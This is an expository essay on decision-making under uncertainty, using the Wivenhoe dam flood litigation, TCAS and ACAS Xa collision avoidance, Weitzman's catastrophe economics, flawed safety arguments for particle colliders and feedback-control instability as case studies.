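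The NSW Court of Appeal found evidence that the engineers had looked at the forecasts. The forecasts had little effect, however, on how much water they released. On the morning of 9 January one of the engineers, Terry Malone, warned in an email that the rain forecast for the next three days could bring in between 500,000 and 1,000,000 megalitres. That afternoon the engineers met, noted that 500,000 megalitres were coming from rain on the ground alone, and kept releases at about 1,400 cubic metres a second. Malone later agreed in cross-examination that by 11 a.m. that day the only reasonable decision was to release more.

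### Was there a warning, and would it have helped?

On 8 January, the four-day forecast for the dams was 100 to 300 millimetres of rain. According to the rainfall figures in the judgment, the catchment averaged a little more than 300 millimetres over those four days. The rainfall was therefore close to the top of a range published several days before the disaster. The disaster was a dropped outcome for any plan that assumed no more rain.

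The engineers had a sign of the flood and time to act on it, since water takes about 16 hours to travel from the dam to Moggill. The last condition for successful replanning is that some action leads to an acceptable outcome, and this held only in part. Roughly half of the river's catchment lies below the dam. The flow from there would have exceeded 5,000 cubic metres a second at Moggill even if Wivenhoe had released no water, so some of the urban area would have flooded whatever the engineers did.

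The flow at Moggill peaked at about 10,700 cubic metres a second. The plaintiff's expert simulated plans that released much more water beforehand, and two of them lowered the peak to about 8,300. If those simulations are right, either plan would have removed a little over a third of the flow above the damaging level. That would have spared many properties, but not the ones low enough to flood at 8,300.

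A forecast that included future rain would also have been too low if the engineers had treated it as certain. On the night of 9 January, the forecast was for 1.2 million megalitres over four days. The court calculated that a steady release of 1,750 cubic metres a second would have kept the lake below 74 metres under that forecast. The engineers were releasing more than that by the next morning, but the lake still rose above 74 metres on 11 January. Inflow peaked that day at more than 11,500 cubic metres a second, and by evening the dam was releasing about 7,500.

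The trial judge said that because underestimating the inflow carried "disproportionate risks", a competent engineer should be very reluctant to choose a low figure from the forecast, and if anything should choose one above the average. Walsh likewise recommended that central banks use a pessimistic nominal value. It is hard to say how pessimistic the engineers' figure should have been, because the forecasts gave ranges without probabilities. An engineer who wanted to compare average costs would have had to supply the probabilities. Michael Manton, a meteorologist who gave evidence, thought the forecasts too unreliable to play a significant part in choosing a strategy, though he accepted that the engineers should have taken the one-day and four-day forecasts into account.

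### What the inquiry and the courts disagreed about

A public inquiry looked at the dam first. It found that the engineers had breached the manual by not relying on forecast rainfall, according to a newspaper account quoted in Crikey, an Australian news site. The inquiry also acknowledged in its final report, quoted in Water Power Magazine's *Queensland floods*, that "a large flood is indistinguishable from a small flood when the first rain falls." According to its interim report, quoted in New Matilda, operators can do very little once the run-off greatly exceeds the space left in a dam.

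In 2019 the trial judge found the operators negligent. He assigned half the liability to Seqwater, which owned the dam, and the rest to SunWater and the State of Queensland, which employed two of the four engineers. SunWater and the state settled. Seqwater appealed and won in 2021.

This reversal did not endorse basing dam releases on rain that had already fallen. In *The optimisation study of the operation of Wivenhoe dam*, McMahon (2018) took the main issue in the claim to be whether release decisions should consider the best available rainfall forecast. On that issue, both courts agreed that the manual required the engineers to use forecasts, though it let them judge how.

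The courts disagreed about how to predict the level of the lake. The trial judge had read the manual as requiring the engineers to assume that they would release no water during the forecast period. The appeal judges objected that such a prediction ignores how the engineers manage the lake. In their example, water flows into the dam at 500 cubic metres a second for four days and flows out at the same rate, so the level stays the same. On the trial judge's reading, the engineers would still have to predict that the lake will gain 172,000 megalitres, and give priority to protecting the cities from flooding even though no flood is coming.

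The trial judge's assumption leaves out recourse. Boyd argued that in certainty-equivalent planning, ignoring recourse does no further harm once the planner has assumed a perfect forecast. At Wivenhoe the assumption did matter, because it raised every predicted lake level, and raised it more the further ahead the engineers looked. The appeal court found that, without the assumption, a competent engineer would have had no reason to expect a lake above 74 metres until the early evening of 9 January.

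But counting on later releases is also risky. Water can leave the dam safely only while the river below has room for it, and heavy rain on the lower catchment takes up that room. As the storm moved south, the engineers were losing their ability to release water safely. A prediction that includes planned releases is too optimistic if the river cannot carry them when they are due.

The outcome of the appeal also depended on a lenient legal test. Queensland law protects a public authority unless its conduct was so unreasonable that no such authority could properly consider it reasonable. Seqwater's engineers had followed the strategy of a senior engineer employed by SunWater, and the court heard no evidence that other dam operators would have found this indefensible. The court also warned against hindsight, since it was not clear on 7 January or for most of 9 January that the cities would flood.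 Passing this test is weak evidence of whether a better planner would have released more water.

The court said that if the engineers should have released more, the proper rate was closer to 2,000 cubic metres a second from the morning of 8 January to the evening of 9 January. That would have freed roughly 90,000 megalitres of storage, only about two hours of inflow at the peak rate. The simulated plans achieved more because they released as much as the river could take without flooding the cities.

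Wivenhoe is therefore good evidence against a forecast that leaves out rain the weather service has predicted. It is weaker evidence against single forecasts in general, because a higher single forecast would have prevented part of the damage and no method could have prevented all of it. The manual's rules and the engineers' reluctance to close two bridges also contributed to the damage.

### Collision alarms on aircraft

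Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb, descend or level off if a collision seems likely. These instructions are called *resolution advisories*. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012) reports that Congress made TCAS compulsory in the United States after a mid-air collision over Cerritos, California. According to Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson's *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (2013), TCAS substantially reduces the risk of collision but is hard to modify.

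In the usual simplified description, TCAS projects the current paths of both aircraft in a straight line and checks whether they come too close. This is a certainty-equivalent forecast with "nobody manoeuvres" as its nominal value, and the system replans as new positions arrive. However, *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010) says that engineers hand-crafted the logic over many years, tuning many parameters and adding rules of thumb whose justification is now lost. TCAS is therefore not a pure example of the method, because such tuning can act as a safety margin.

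The same paper proposes replacing the hand-written rules with logic that a computer derives from a model, which assigns a probability to each way the two aircraft might move. The resulting system, ACAS X, chooses advisories by optimising over this model, which makes it much closer to expected-cost planning.

A collision alarm that used a more pessimistic forecast would give more warnings, but could leave the aircraft with less protection. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, point out that a missed or late detection can lead to a collision, but false alarms may teach pilots to ignore the system (TCAS). According to Smith (2013), in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling*, TCAS already alerts so frequently during approaches to closely spaced parallel runways that pilots often switch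 its advisories off.

### The same encounters, flown twice

The *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compares the current version of TCAS with ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for large aircraft. For this report, EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation organisation, ran both systems through the same simulated encounters with the same model of how pilots respond. In this model, a pilot starts to follow the first advisory after five seconds and then climbs or descends at 1,500 feet a minute.

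Real flights contain too few dangerous encounters for such a test, even in the 12 million flight hours of European radar data that EUROCONTROL collected. EUROCONTROL therefore built a statistical model from the closest recorded encounters and used it to generate millions of new ones. In these, the aircraft always pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally, so whether they nearly collide depends on their heights. EUROCONTROL then weighted the results to match real traffic, as in importance sampling. The safety runs took about three months of computing.

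In this test, a near mid-air collision means the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. With neither system on board, the weighted encounters contained 3,835 near mid-air collisions.

| Measure | TCAS | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Near collisions left, as a share of those with no system | about 4.9% | 3.7–4.2% |
| Resolution advisories in recorded encounters | 1,624 | 638 |
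| Very close recorded encounters with no corrective advisory | 2 of 86 | 13 of 86 |

Both systems prevent at least about 95 per cent of near collisions. Of the 3,835, roughly 190 still occur with TCAS and between 140 and 160 with ACAS Xa. ACAS Xa also gives 60 per cent fewer advisories in the recorded encounters. Designers can make any alarm safer by having it sound more often, or reduce its alerts by letting it miss more threats, so an improvement on both measures is stronger evidence for the new method than an improvement on only one.

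Some of that improvement comes from better information. ACAS Xa is 24 per cent safer than TCAS when it can use the positions that other aircraft broadcast, and 16 per cent safer when the other aircraft broadcasts nothing. The second figure is the fairer estimate of what the new logic adds, but it still compares two complete designs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of replacing one forecast with many.

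### When the other pilot does something else

If both aircraft carry a collision-avoidance system and both pilots obey it, fewer than 0.2 per cent of near collisions remain with either design, and EUROCONTROL found no significant difference between the designs across the whole airspace. Because the two systems coordinate and the pilots comply, the outcome is close to the planner's prediction, and treating uncertainty better can improve little.

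The difference is much larger when one pilot ignores the advisory, with ACAS Xa's risk about 47 per cent lower than that of TCAS. This is a practical benefit because, according to the report, many pilots in European airspace do not follow their advisories adequately.

An earlier version of TCAS had a weakness of this kind. EUROCONTROL illustrates it with two aircraft converging at the same height. One receives a late instruction from air traffic control and manoeuvres in a way that defeats the first TCAS advisory. The only remedy is to reverse that advisory in time, which the old version often failed to do. After accidents including the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, engineers added a feature that checks whether the aircraft are following the advisories and reverses them if necessary.

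That repair improved replanning but left the rest of the method unchanged. The old version had received new positions throughout, but its rules did not lead to the right conclusion. Replanning can fail even when the sign arrives in time to act, if the planner keeps relying on an assumption that the latest observations contradict. According to EUROCONTROL, ACAS Xa was more than three times as safe as the corrected TCAS in American tests of such encounters.

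### Where the probability model did worse

TCAS was still better than ACAS Xa between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system. The difference was statistically significant but very small compared with the overall gain. EUROCONTROL traced it to encounters in which one aircraft was climbing or descending after another. When a pilot's path crossed the other aircraft's altitude, ACAS Xa sometimes told the pilot to level off, which could create a near collision where there would have been none. A planner that is best on average over its model can therefore be worse than a rule of thumb in a particular kind of encounter.

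The last row of the table looks more worrying, because ACAS Xa gave no corrective advisory in 15 per cent of very close encounters, well above the 5 per cent that European experts had set as a guide. In all of these cases the aircraft approached each other very slowly. The safety simulations showed no substantial increase in collision risk from the missing advisories, and the expert groups accepted them in exchange for fewer alarms. One would expect this behaviour from an expected-cost planner, which does not intervene in a frightening situation if its estimate of the probability of harm is low enough. Safety in these encounters therefore depends on that estimate being right.

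EUROCONTROL looked mainly for measures on which ACAS Xa did worse. It compared this to looking for black swans, since not finding one doesn't prove that none exist. The encounters represent traffic from 2015 and 2016, plus one day from 2018. The previous European model had not adequately covered encounters like the one over Überlingen. EUROCONTROL recommended that Europe accept the system and keep monitoring it in service.

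### Power grids and economic models

Grid operators hold reserves sized for the worst day they prepare for, so a blackout does not by itself show that single-forecast planning failed. Suppose an operator's extreme winter scenario has demand 3,000 megawatts above the forecast and 2,000 megawatts of generators out of action, so it keeps 5,000 megawatts spare. A storm then pushes demand 5,000 megawatts above the forecast and stops 8,000 megawatts of generation, leaving the grid 8,000 megawatts short. The operator underestimated how bad the day could be, and an expected-cost planner with the same worst case would have had no reason to keep a larger reserve.

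Cold weather makes this error easy to commit because it raises demand and disables generators at the same time. If each problem occurs in one winter out of 100 and the operator treats them as independent, it will expect both in one winter out of 10,000. If the same cold spell causes both, they occur together in one winter out of 100. To find out whether the planning method caused a blackout, one would therefore have to compare what happened with both the operator's central forecast and its extreme scenario.

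In economics, the single forecast can be built into the model itself. Economists often simplify a model by *linearising* it, which means replacing its curves with straight lines that fit well near normal conditions. If $f$ is the effect of a shock, $\bar w$ its normal value and $s$ a surprise that averages zero, the linearised model uses

$$f(\bar w+s)\approx f(\bar w)+f'(\bar w)\,s$$

The average of the right-hand side is $f(\bar w)$, however widely the surprise varies. If the cost is also quadratic and policy has no limits, Simon and Theil's theorem applies, so the model's optimal policy is the same for a calm world as for a turbulent one.

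Suppose banks hold 8 units of capital, lose 1 unit in a normal year, and cut their lending only if losses exceed their capital. A loss slightly above 1 has no effect on lending, so a model linearised around the normal loss treats lending as constant. It predicts that a loss of 20 would leave lending unchanged, even though that loss exceeds the banks' capital.

This case resembles the flood at the bridge, but the remedy is different. The truck's planner could have found the collapse by using more of its model. An economist who runs a million random shocks through the linearised banking model will never see lending fall, because linearising it removed the threshold. Averaging over outcomes helps only if the economist first restores the threshold.

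## Catastrophes the model does not contain

An economist who remembers that banks can fail can put the missing threshold back into the model. The problem is harder when nobody has thought of the disaster, because a more careful calculation with the same model will not reveal it.

The planner's model lists only two outcomes for the bridge, "clear" and "congested". A crossing costs 10 dollars when the road is clear, which is nine days in ten, and 30 dollars when it is congested. The detour costs 40 dollars. The bridge also collapses once in a thousand crossings, at a loss of 100,000 dollars, but the model does not include this outcome.

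| Method | Result for the bridge | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Single forecast (most likely value) | 10 dollars | Cross |
| Expected cost | 12 dollars | Cross |
| CVaR, worst 5 per cent | 30 dollars | Cross |
| Worst case | 30 dollars | Cross |
| Chance constraint on a collapse | Probability 0, so any limit allows it | Cross |

The true average cost of a crossing is about 112 dollars. No setting of these methods would bring the planner's estimate near that figure, because each method either averages the modelled costs or picks the largest, which is 30 dollars. The exponential criterion cannot exceed 30 dollars either, however strong the aversion to large losses. A full expected-cost planner therefore underestimates the cost, as a certainty-equivalent planner does.

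Learning from experience may not help either. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how well it predicted the evidence, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. If every hypothesis rules out a bridge collapse and the bridge then collapses, the update is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

### An adversary with the same list

A planner that distrusts its model may be less protected than it seems, because Hansen and Sargent limit the imagined adversary who distorts its forecasts. They cap the sum of the squared shifts the adversary can make to the shocks, with later shifts counting for less.

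For Gaussian shocks, half the squared shift, measured in standard deviations, equals the *relative entropy* between the distorted distribution and the original. If the planner's model gives outcome $i$ the probability $p_i$ and the adversary changes it to $q_i$, the relative entropy is

$$D=\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Suppose the adversary raises the chance of a collapse to 1 in 100. The relative entropy this takes depends on the chance of a collapse in the planner's model.

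| Chance of collapse in the model | Relative entropy needed to raise it to 1 in 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.014 |
| 1 in a million | 0.082 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.22 |
| 0 | Infinite |

An adversary with a limit of 0.1 can turn a one-in-a-million collapse into a serious danger, but no finite limit lets it add a collapse that has zero probability in the model. An engineer who can identify the collapse could therefore include it with a tiny probability, which the adversary could then raise, but this doesn't help with disasters that nobody has identified.

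### Limits on size and distance

Other methods assume a limit on the size of a disturbance instead of its probability. If an engineer designs a tube MPC controller for any river level up to 10 metres, the controller guards against a 10-metre flood from any cause, even if the records contain no such flood.

A related approach lets the adversary move probability from one outcome to another, with a penalty equal to the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the smallest total penalty for turning one into the other.

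Suppose the river was at 0 metres on every recorded day, and the engineer allows an average movement of 1 centimetre. The adversary can then move a probability of 0.002 to a level just above 5 metres, where the bridge fails, since 0.002 × 5 metres is 1 centimetre. Crossing now costs 210 dollars on average, so the truck takes the detour. The same change has infinite relative entropy, so any finite limit on relative entropy would rule it out.

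The planner's decision depends on the engineer's allowance, and anything above 1.5 millimetres stops the truck. The same allowance would also stop the truck at a bridge that floods never reach, if the engineer measured distance the same way. Both methods also need a quantity already in the model. No change in the water level will produce a ship that hits a pier on a calm day, or make high water affect a bridge that the model treats as indestructible.

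### What a thousand safe crossings prove

When a collapse is in the model, its probability may still be wrong, and a clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. If the bridge collapses with probability $p$ on each crossing, independently of the others, the chance of $n$ safe crossings in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with such a record, set this chance to 5 per cent:

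$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 1,000 safe crossings, the 95 per cent upper limit on the collapse rate is about 0.003. At that rate, collapses would cost an average of 300 dollars a crossing. Bringing the limit down to the break-even rate of 3 in 10,000 would take about 10,000 safe crossings. If a collapse cost a million dollars, the break-even rate would be lower, and reaching it would take about 100,000.

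The rule also assumes that each crossing is an independent test. If 20 trucks crossed on each of 50 days, the record contains 1,000 crossings but only 50 days of weather. For a bridge that fails in floods, the upper limit on the chance of failure is then about 6 per cent a day.

The limit of 0.003 is the highest rate consistent with the record, but a planner that minimises average cost needs an average over all possible rates, which depends on what it believed beforehand. If it began by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, its average after 1,000 safe crossings is 1 in 1,002. It then estimates the cost of crossing at about 110 dollars and takes the detour. If it began with knowledge equivalent to 10,000 safe crossings of similar bridges, its average after the same 1,000 crossings is about 1 in 11,000. It then estimates the cost at about 19 dollars and crosses the bridge.

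### Disasters of unknown size

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Weitzman described a much more extreme case of this dependence on prior beliefs. He argued that when people must estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data, the expected value of protection against catastrophe can be infinite.

His model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Let $C$ be future consumption, with today's consumption set to 1, and let $Y=\ln C$. Marginal utility is $C^{-r}$, where $r$ measures risk aversion, so an extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable as people get poorer. The amount that society should give up now for one certain unit in the future is proportional to the average of $e^{-rY}$. If $Y$ has a normal distribution with known mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, that average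 is finite:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-rY}\right]=e^{-r\mu+r^2s^2/2}$$

Suppose instead that society does not know $s$ and has to estimate it from a finite number of observations. With a standard prior, predictions of $Y$ then follow Student's $t$ distribution, which gives much more probability to extremes. With ten observations, the chance of a result ten estimated standard deviations below the mean is about 8 in 10 million, compared with less than 1 in $10^{23}$ under the normal distribution. The tail of the $t$ distribution shrinks as a power of the distance below the mean, while marginal utility grows exponentially with that distance. Their product therefore grows without limit, and average marginal utility is infinite. More data makes the tail thinner, but the average remains infinite for any finite number of observations.

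Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, simplifies the argument by describing the tail of consumption directly. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a fraction $c$ of its present level is $c^k$. The average marginal utility is

$$\int_0^1 k\,c^{\,k-1-r}\,dc$$

This equals $k/(k-r)$ if $k$ is greater than $r$, and otherwise it is infinite. With $k=3$ and $r=2$, the average is 3. With $k=3$ and $r=4$, the result depends almost entirely on the analyst's cutoff. Ignoring all falls to below 1 per cent of present consumption gives 297, and ignoring only falls to below 0.1 per cent gives 2,997.

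Weitzman applied the idea to global warming. He combined 22 published studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide and added a rough allowance for gases escaping from thawing soils. He estimated a 5 per cent chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C, and a 1 per cent chance that it would warm by more than 20°C. He called these estimates "unbelievably crude" and said his point was that better ones are difficult to make.

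### Objections to the infinite result

Nordhaus objects that a society with Weitzman's utility function would pay 10 trillion dollars to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were 1 in $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$, which no real society would do. In *Economics meets statistics*, Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues (2013) attribute this result to combining a power utility function with a heavy-tailed distribution. Economists chose the power function because it works well at ordinary levels of consumption, but it becomes infinitely steep at zero consumption. The combined model therefore falls outside the range where expected utility theory has a justification. With other utility functions, they get finite answers even with heavy tails, and the resulting climate policies change little under reasonable changes to the inputs.

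This is a good objection to the infinity, and Weitzman largely accepted it in advance. To get a finite answer, he put a very large but finite value on avoiding the end of civilisation, much as regulators put a value on a statistical life. The best policy then depends heavily on that value, which nobody knows how to measure.

Nordhaus also argues that the evidence limits the tail. From 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data, he derives an upper limit of about 12°C for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, and a firm upper limit rules out the infinite result in this version. He criticises Weitzman for averaging the studies' 95th percentiles, which exaggerates the tail if the studies are even partly independent. Weitzman had already argued in his paper that even if physics limits the temperature, economists know so little about the damage at 10°C that the loss is still open-ended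 for practical purposes.

Nordhaus examined falls in output per head in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He estimated the exponent $k$ at about 4.2 for all the large falls, but only about 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75, for falls of more than 70 per cent. He concludes that the tail is too thin for the infinite result, which he says requires $r$ to exceed $k$ by at least 1. The extra 1 appears to be a slip, because his estimates describe the chance of falling below a given level, as in the formula above, and the average is then infinite as soon as $r$ reaches $k$. A common choice of $r$ is 2, which is less than one standard error below 2.4. The data also include only the kinds of disaster that happened to countries between 1950 and 2007.

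The most important objection for planning is that Weitzman's theorem contains no choice between policies. If no policy could deflect the asteroid, its enormous expected harm would be the same under every policy and so give no reason to prefer one. The reservoir keeper's variance cancelled in the same way. Nordhaus counts problems where certainty equivalence holds among those where the tails are irrelevant.

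He also suggests a practical test. Suppose a city decides how far to keep buildings from an earthquake fault by considering only earthquakes with at least a 1 per cent chance each year. It can repeat the calculation with cut-offs of 0.1 per cent, 0.01 per cent and so on. If the safe distance settles at 100 metres, the city can stop. If it keeps growing to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, the rarest earthquakes determine the distance, and any cut-off is arbitrary. The test works only for earthquakes that can be represented in the model.

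Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particulars. Despite the objections, it still seems true that data from ordinary times cannot settle the probability of extreme events, so an expected-cost planner may have to rely on an assumption for the most important number in its calculation.

### The chance that the analysis is wrong

An assessment of a rare disaster depends on a chain of assumptions and calculations, any of which may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, separate the risk that an analysis reports from the risk that the analysis is flawed. Let $X$ be the disaster and $A$ the event that the argument in the analysis is sound. Then

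$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid\text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)$$

A safety report gives only $P(X\mid A)$, the probability of the disaster $X$ if the report's argument is sound ($A$). Even if this probability is zero, the true probability of the disaster can be above zero, because the argument may be unsound and the disaster may be possible in that case.

Suppose an engineer's report puts the chance of a collapse at one in a million per crossing, one report in 100 contains a serious mistake, and a bridge with a mistaken report collapses in one crossing out of 20. The total probability is

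$$0.000001\times0.99+0.05\times0.01\approx0.0005$$

At the report's figure, a crossing costs 10.10 dollars on average. Including the chance of a mistake raises the expected cost to about 60 dollars, so the truck should take the 40-dollar detour. The engineer's figure accounts for only 0.2 per cent of the total risk, so refining it from one in a million to one in a billion would lower the expected cost by ten cents.

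The 1-in-20 figure is the weak point of this calculation. If a bridge with a mistaken report collapsed in only 1 crossing out of 100, a crossing would cost about 20 dollars and the truck should use the bridge. The choice switches at about 3 in 100, and there is no obvious way to tell whether the true rate is higher or lower, since "mistaken" covers both a misprint in a table and a missing pier. Ord and colleagues say crude estimates are often enough to change how we see a risk, but they admit this term is the hardest to evaluate.

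Retraction rates give some evidence of how often arguments fail. By one estimate, journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all received the scrutiny that leading ones do. This is probably a lower bound, because retractions miss many errors, although the rate in physics may differ. Nuclear weapons designers made a serious error of this kind in the 1954 Castle Bravo test, even though they were experts who knew the stakes. Their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, so the outcomes they considered did not include the actual yield. They predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

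One safety analysis put the chance that the RHIC particle collider in New York would destroy the Earth at less than 2 in a billion per year. It relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying it. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of containing a mistake, which is far above the risk it reported.

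Five years after the collider started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument that it was safe. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be here to notice if it had not survived. But correcting for this lowered the estimated risk to less than one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument for safety can still have a true conclusion, which is one reason $P(X\mid\text{not }A)$ is so hard to guess.

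For the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The risk would then be acceptable only if the chance of disaster given a flaw were below 0.15 per cent. They thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without a substantive argument. A physicist might reply that most errors in a proof of safety would leave the Earth just as safe, but nobody has a sample of flawed collider reports from which to estimate the chance of disaster.

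Extremely small probability estimates are the most suspect. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who worked on the CERN safety analysis, spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$. Almost any chance of a mistake in the analysis is many orders of magnitude larger.

A second, independent argument helps more than a more precise first one. If another engineer checks the bridge by a different method and also has a 1 in 100 chance of a serious mistake, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000. The average cost of a crossing falls from about $60 to $10.60. But if the two engineers share the same survey, software or training, they may make the same mistake.

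### Feedback against unknown causes

A planner can sometimes correct a problem without knowing its cause. Suppose an underground spring that nobody has modelled adds 10 millimetres of water a day to the reservoir. If the keeper follows a plan fixed in advance, the water rises a metre in 100 days. If the keeper instead measures the level every morning and releases half of any excess, the level settles at 20 millimetres above the target. Such correction is the best argument for replanning when the model is incomplete, but it works only if the problem grows slowly enough.

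Feedback also depends on a model of what the correction will do, and if that model is wrong, feedback can create the danger. Under the separation principle, combining the best estimator with the best controller is optimal if the model is exact. Doyle showed in 1978 that such combinations have no guaranteed *stability margin*, meaning that for any amount of model error, however small, at least one of them can become unstable.

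His proof is a counterexample with two state variables, one control and one measurement. Let $f$ be the strength of the controller's response and $d$ the strength of the estimator's. If the control is really $m$ times as powerful as the model assumes, the system can be stable only if

$$1+(1-m)fd>0,\quad\text{or}\quad m<1+\frac{1}{fd}$$

The system becomes unstable if the control is slightly more than 1 per cent too strong when $f=d=10$, or just above 0.01 per cent too strong when $f=d=100$. Penalizing deviations more heavily and assuming more noise gives larger values of $f$ and $d$, so the margin for error can be made arbitrarily small. By contrast, the standard optimal controller that sees the whole state keeps the system stable when the control is anywhere from just over half to many times its expected strength.

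Doyle's result means that being optimal for the model is no evidence that a controller is safe outside it. It doesn't mean that most controllers of this type are fragile. Engineers can calculate the margin for a particular design and give up some performance to widen it.

In the early 1980s Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed that the adaptive controllers of the time, even though they kept updating their models, could still go unstable when the real system had fast dynamics that the model left out. A persistent disturbance, even a small one, could make the controller slowly raise its own settings until it set off those dynamics.

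Suppose, for example, that a controller increases the strength of its response at each step by the square of the latest error. Noise keeps the error at about 0.1, so the strength rises by 0.01 a step. If an unmodelled delay makes the system unstable above a strength of 10, a controller that starts near zero will work well for almost 1,000 steps and then fail. Its good record is no evidence that the next step is safe, because the controller is changing. Engineers have since designed adaptive controllers that avoid this, for example by not adapting to errors small enough to be noise.

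### Fixing problems as they appear

People also use feedback over longer periods, when they repair each fault after it causes an accident. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an online forum post, argues that this approach cannot deal with the rarest disasters. Its example is a fire insurer that takes in 2.5 million dollars a month. Claims of about 5 million come roughly once a year, and claims of about 25 million once a decade. The general pattern is that claims of about $N$ million come once in $N^{1.5}$ months. After each large fire, the insurer finds a way to prevent fires of that kind. Within a few decades it has eliminated most fires, but it has done nothing about the largest ones and no longer has the smaller fires that served as warnings.

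According to the post, the expected loss is infinite both before and after the repairs. The frequencies it gives don't support this if they are for claims of at least the stated size. On that reading, the average loss is about 3 million dollars a month, and preventing every fire below 25 million removes four-fifths of it. Repairing faults one at a time would therefore turn this insurer's loss into a profit. But the remaining fifth comes from claims of 25 million or more, which occur about once a decade, after years in which nothing seems wrong.

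Commenters on the post also objected that an insurer's losses have a ceiling, since it can't pay out more than the total of its policies. They added that small fires give no warning of a disaster with an unrelated cause, so preventing them removes no warning of it. The post's author agreed that most real problems of this kind come from many different rare faults rather than single enormous ones. With 100 components, there are more than a billion combinations of six that might interact badly, too many to wait for each to fail once.

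One comment describes an accident at the trading firm Knight Capital in August 2012, when somebody connected a program that generated random test orders to the real stock market. The firm fixed the problem in about 45 minutes, but by then it was ruined.

### Precautions without a named disaster

Some precautions reduce the loss from a catastrophe whatever its cause. Suppose ten trucks must cross the bridge. If they cross in a convoy, a collapse could destroy all ten, a loss of a million dollars. If they cross one at a time, a collapse destroys only one, and the rest can stop. Waiting costs 50 dollars in total and saves 900,000 dollars if the bridge falls, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a collapse is above 1 in 18,000. This assumes that spacing the trucks out doesn't change that chance.

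The owner only needs to judge whether the combined probability of all possible causes exceeds 1 in 18,000, without estimating floods, ships and rust separately. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, recommends a similar break-even analysis for regulators who know the possible range of costs and benefits but not the probabilities. He notes that it fails when the range is too wide, for example when the harm could be anything from nothing to human extinction.

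Reversible steps limit exposure over time. A logging company that fears some unknown effect could fell a tenth of the forest and wait a year. This protects the company only if a small cut reveals the harm, but a slope may not give way until half the trees are gone. Slack also has drawbacks. Keeping a reservoir half empty protects a town from unexpected floods but leaves it more exposed to unexpected droughts.

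An expected-cost planner has no reason to take any of these precautions if its model contains no disaster for them to prevent. Somebody outside the model has to require them, and that person needs some idea of when the model is likely to be incomplete. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, suggests that one sign is two credible models giving completely different predictions. In that case, the people who built them probably don't understand the system, and the truth may differ from both.

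Farber also describes Robust Decision Making, a method from the RAND research institute. Analysts run each plan through hundreds to hundreds of thousands of combinations of assumptions, look for the conditions under which it fails, and then redesign it. This can reveal dangerous combinations that nobody had considered, although each run still uses the quantities in the analysts' model. Another of his methods scores each action by a weighted average of its best and worst plausible outcomes. For the bridge, the score is $10+100{,}000a$ dollars, where $a$ is the weight on the worst outcome, so the truck takes the detour if $a$ is above 0.0003, which is also the break-even probability of a collapse. The planner doesn't have to estimate that probability, but still has to choose $a$, which affects the decision in the same way.

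The main objection to general caution is that people can imagine disasters without limit. Sunstein describes a society that faces as many as 1,000 possible catastrophes with unknown probabilities, along with many less severe but still serious hazards with known probabilities. If it spends whatever it takes to eliminate even one of the catastrophes, it may have nothing left for a hazard with a 90 per cent chance of occurring. He concludes that planning for the worst case makes most sense when one option has a far worse worst case than the other and avoiding it sacrifices little.

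Imagined disasters can also count against every action at once, including doing nothing. Ord and colleagues consider the worry that dropping a pencil might somehow destroy the world. They reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two dangers cancel. The same reasoning applies to the truck, since an unknown danger could be on the detour as easily as on the bridge. A disaster is a reason to prefer one action only if some mechanism, record or physical difference indicates that it is more likely or more harmful under the other.

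This answer works well for pencils, but it requires a judgement about which mechanisms are plausible. Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher whom Sunstein discusses, would apply worst-case planning only to realistic threats. Sunstein points out that dismissing a threat as unrealistic already assigns it a very low probability. The planner must therefore still estimate the chance of something it has never seen.

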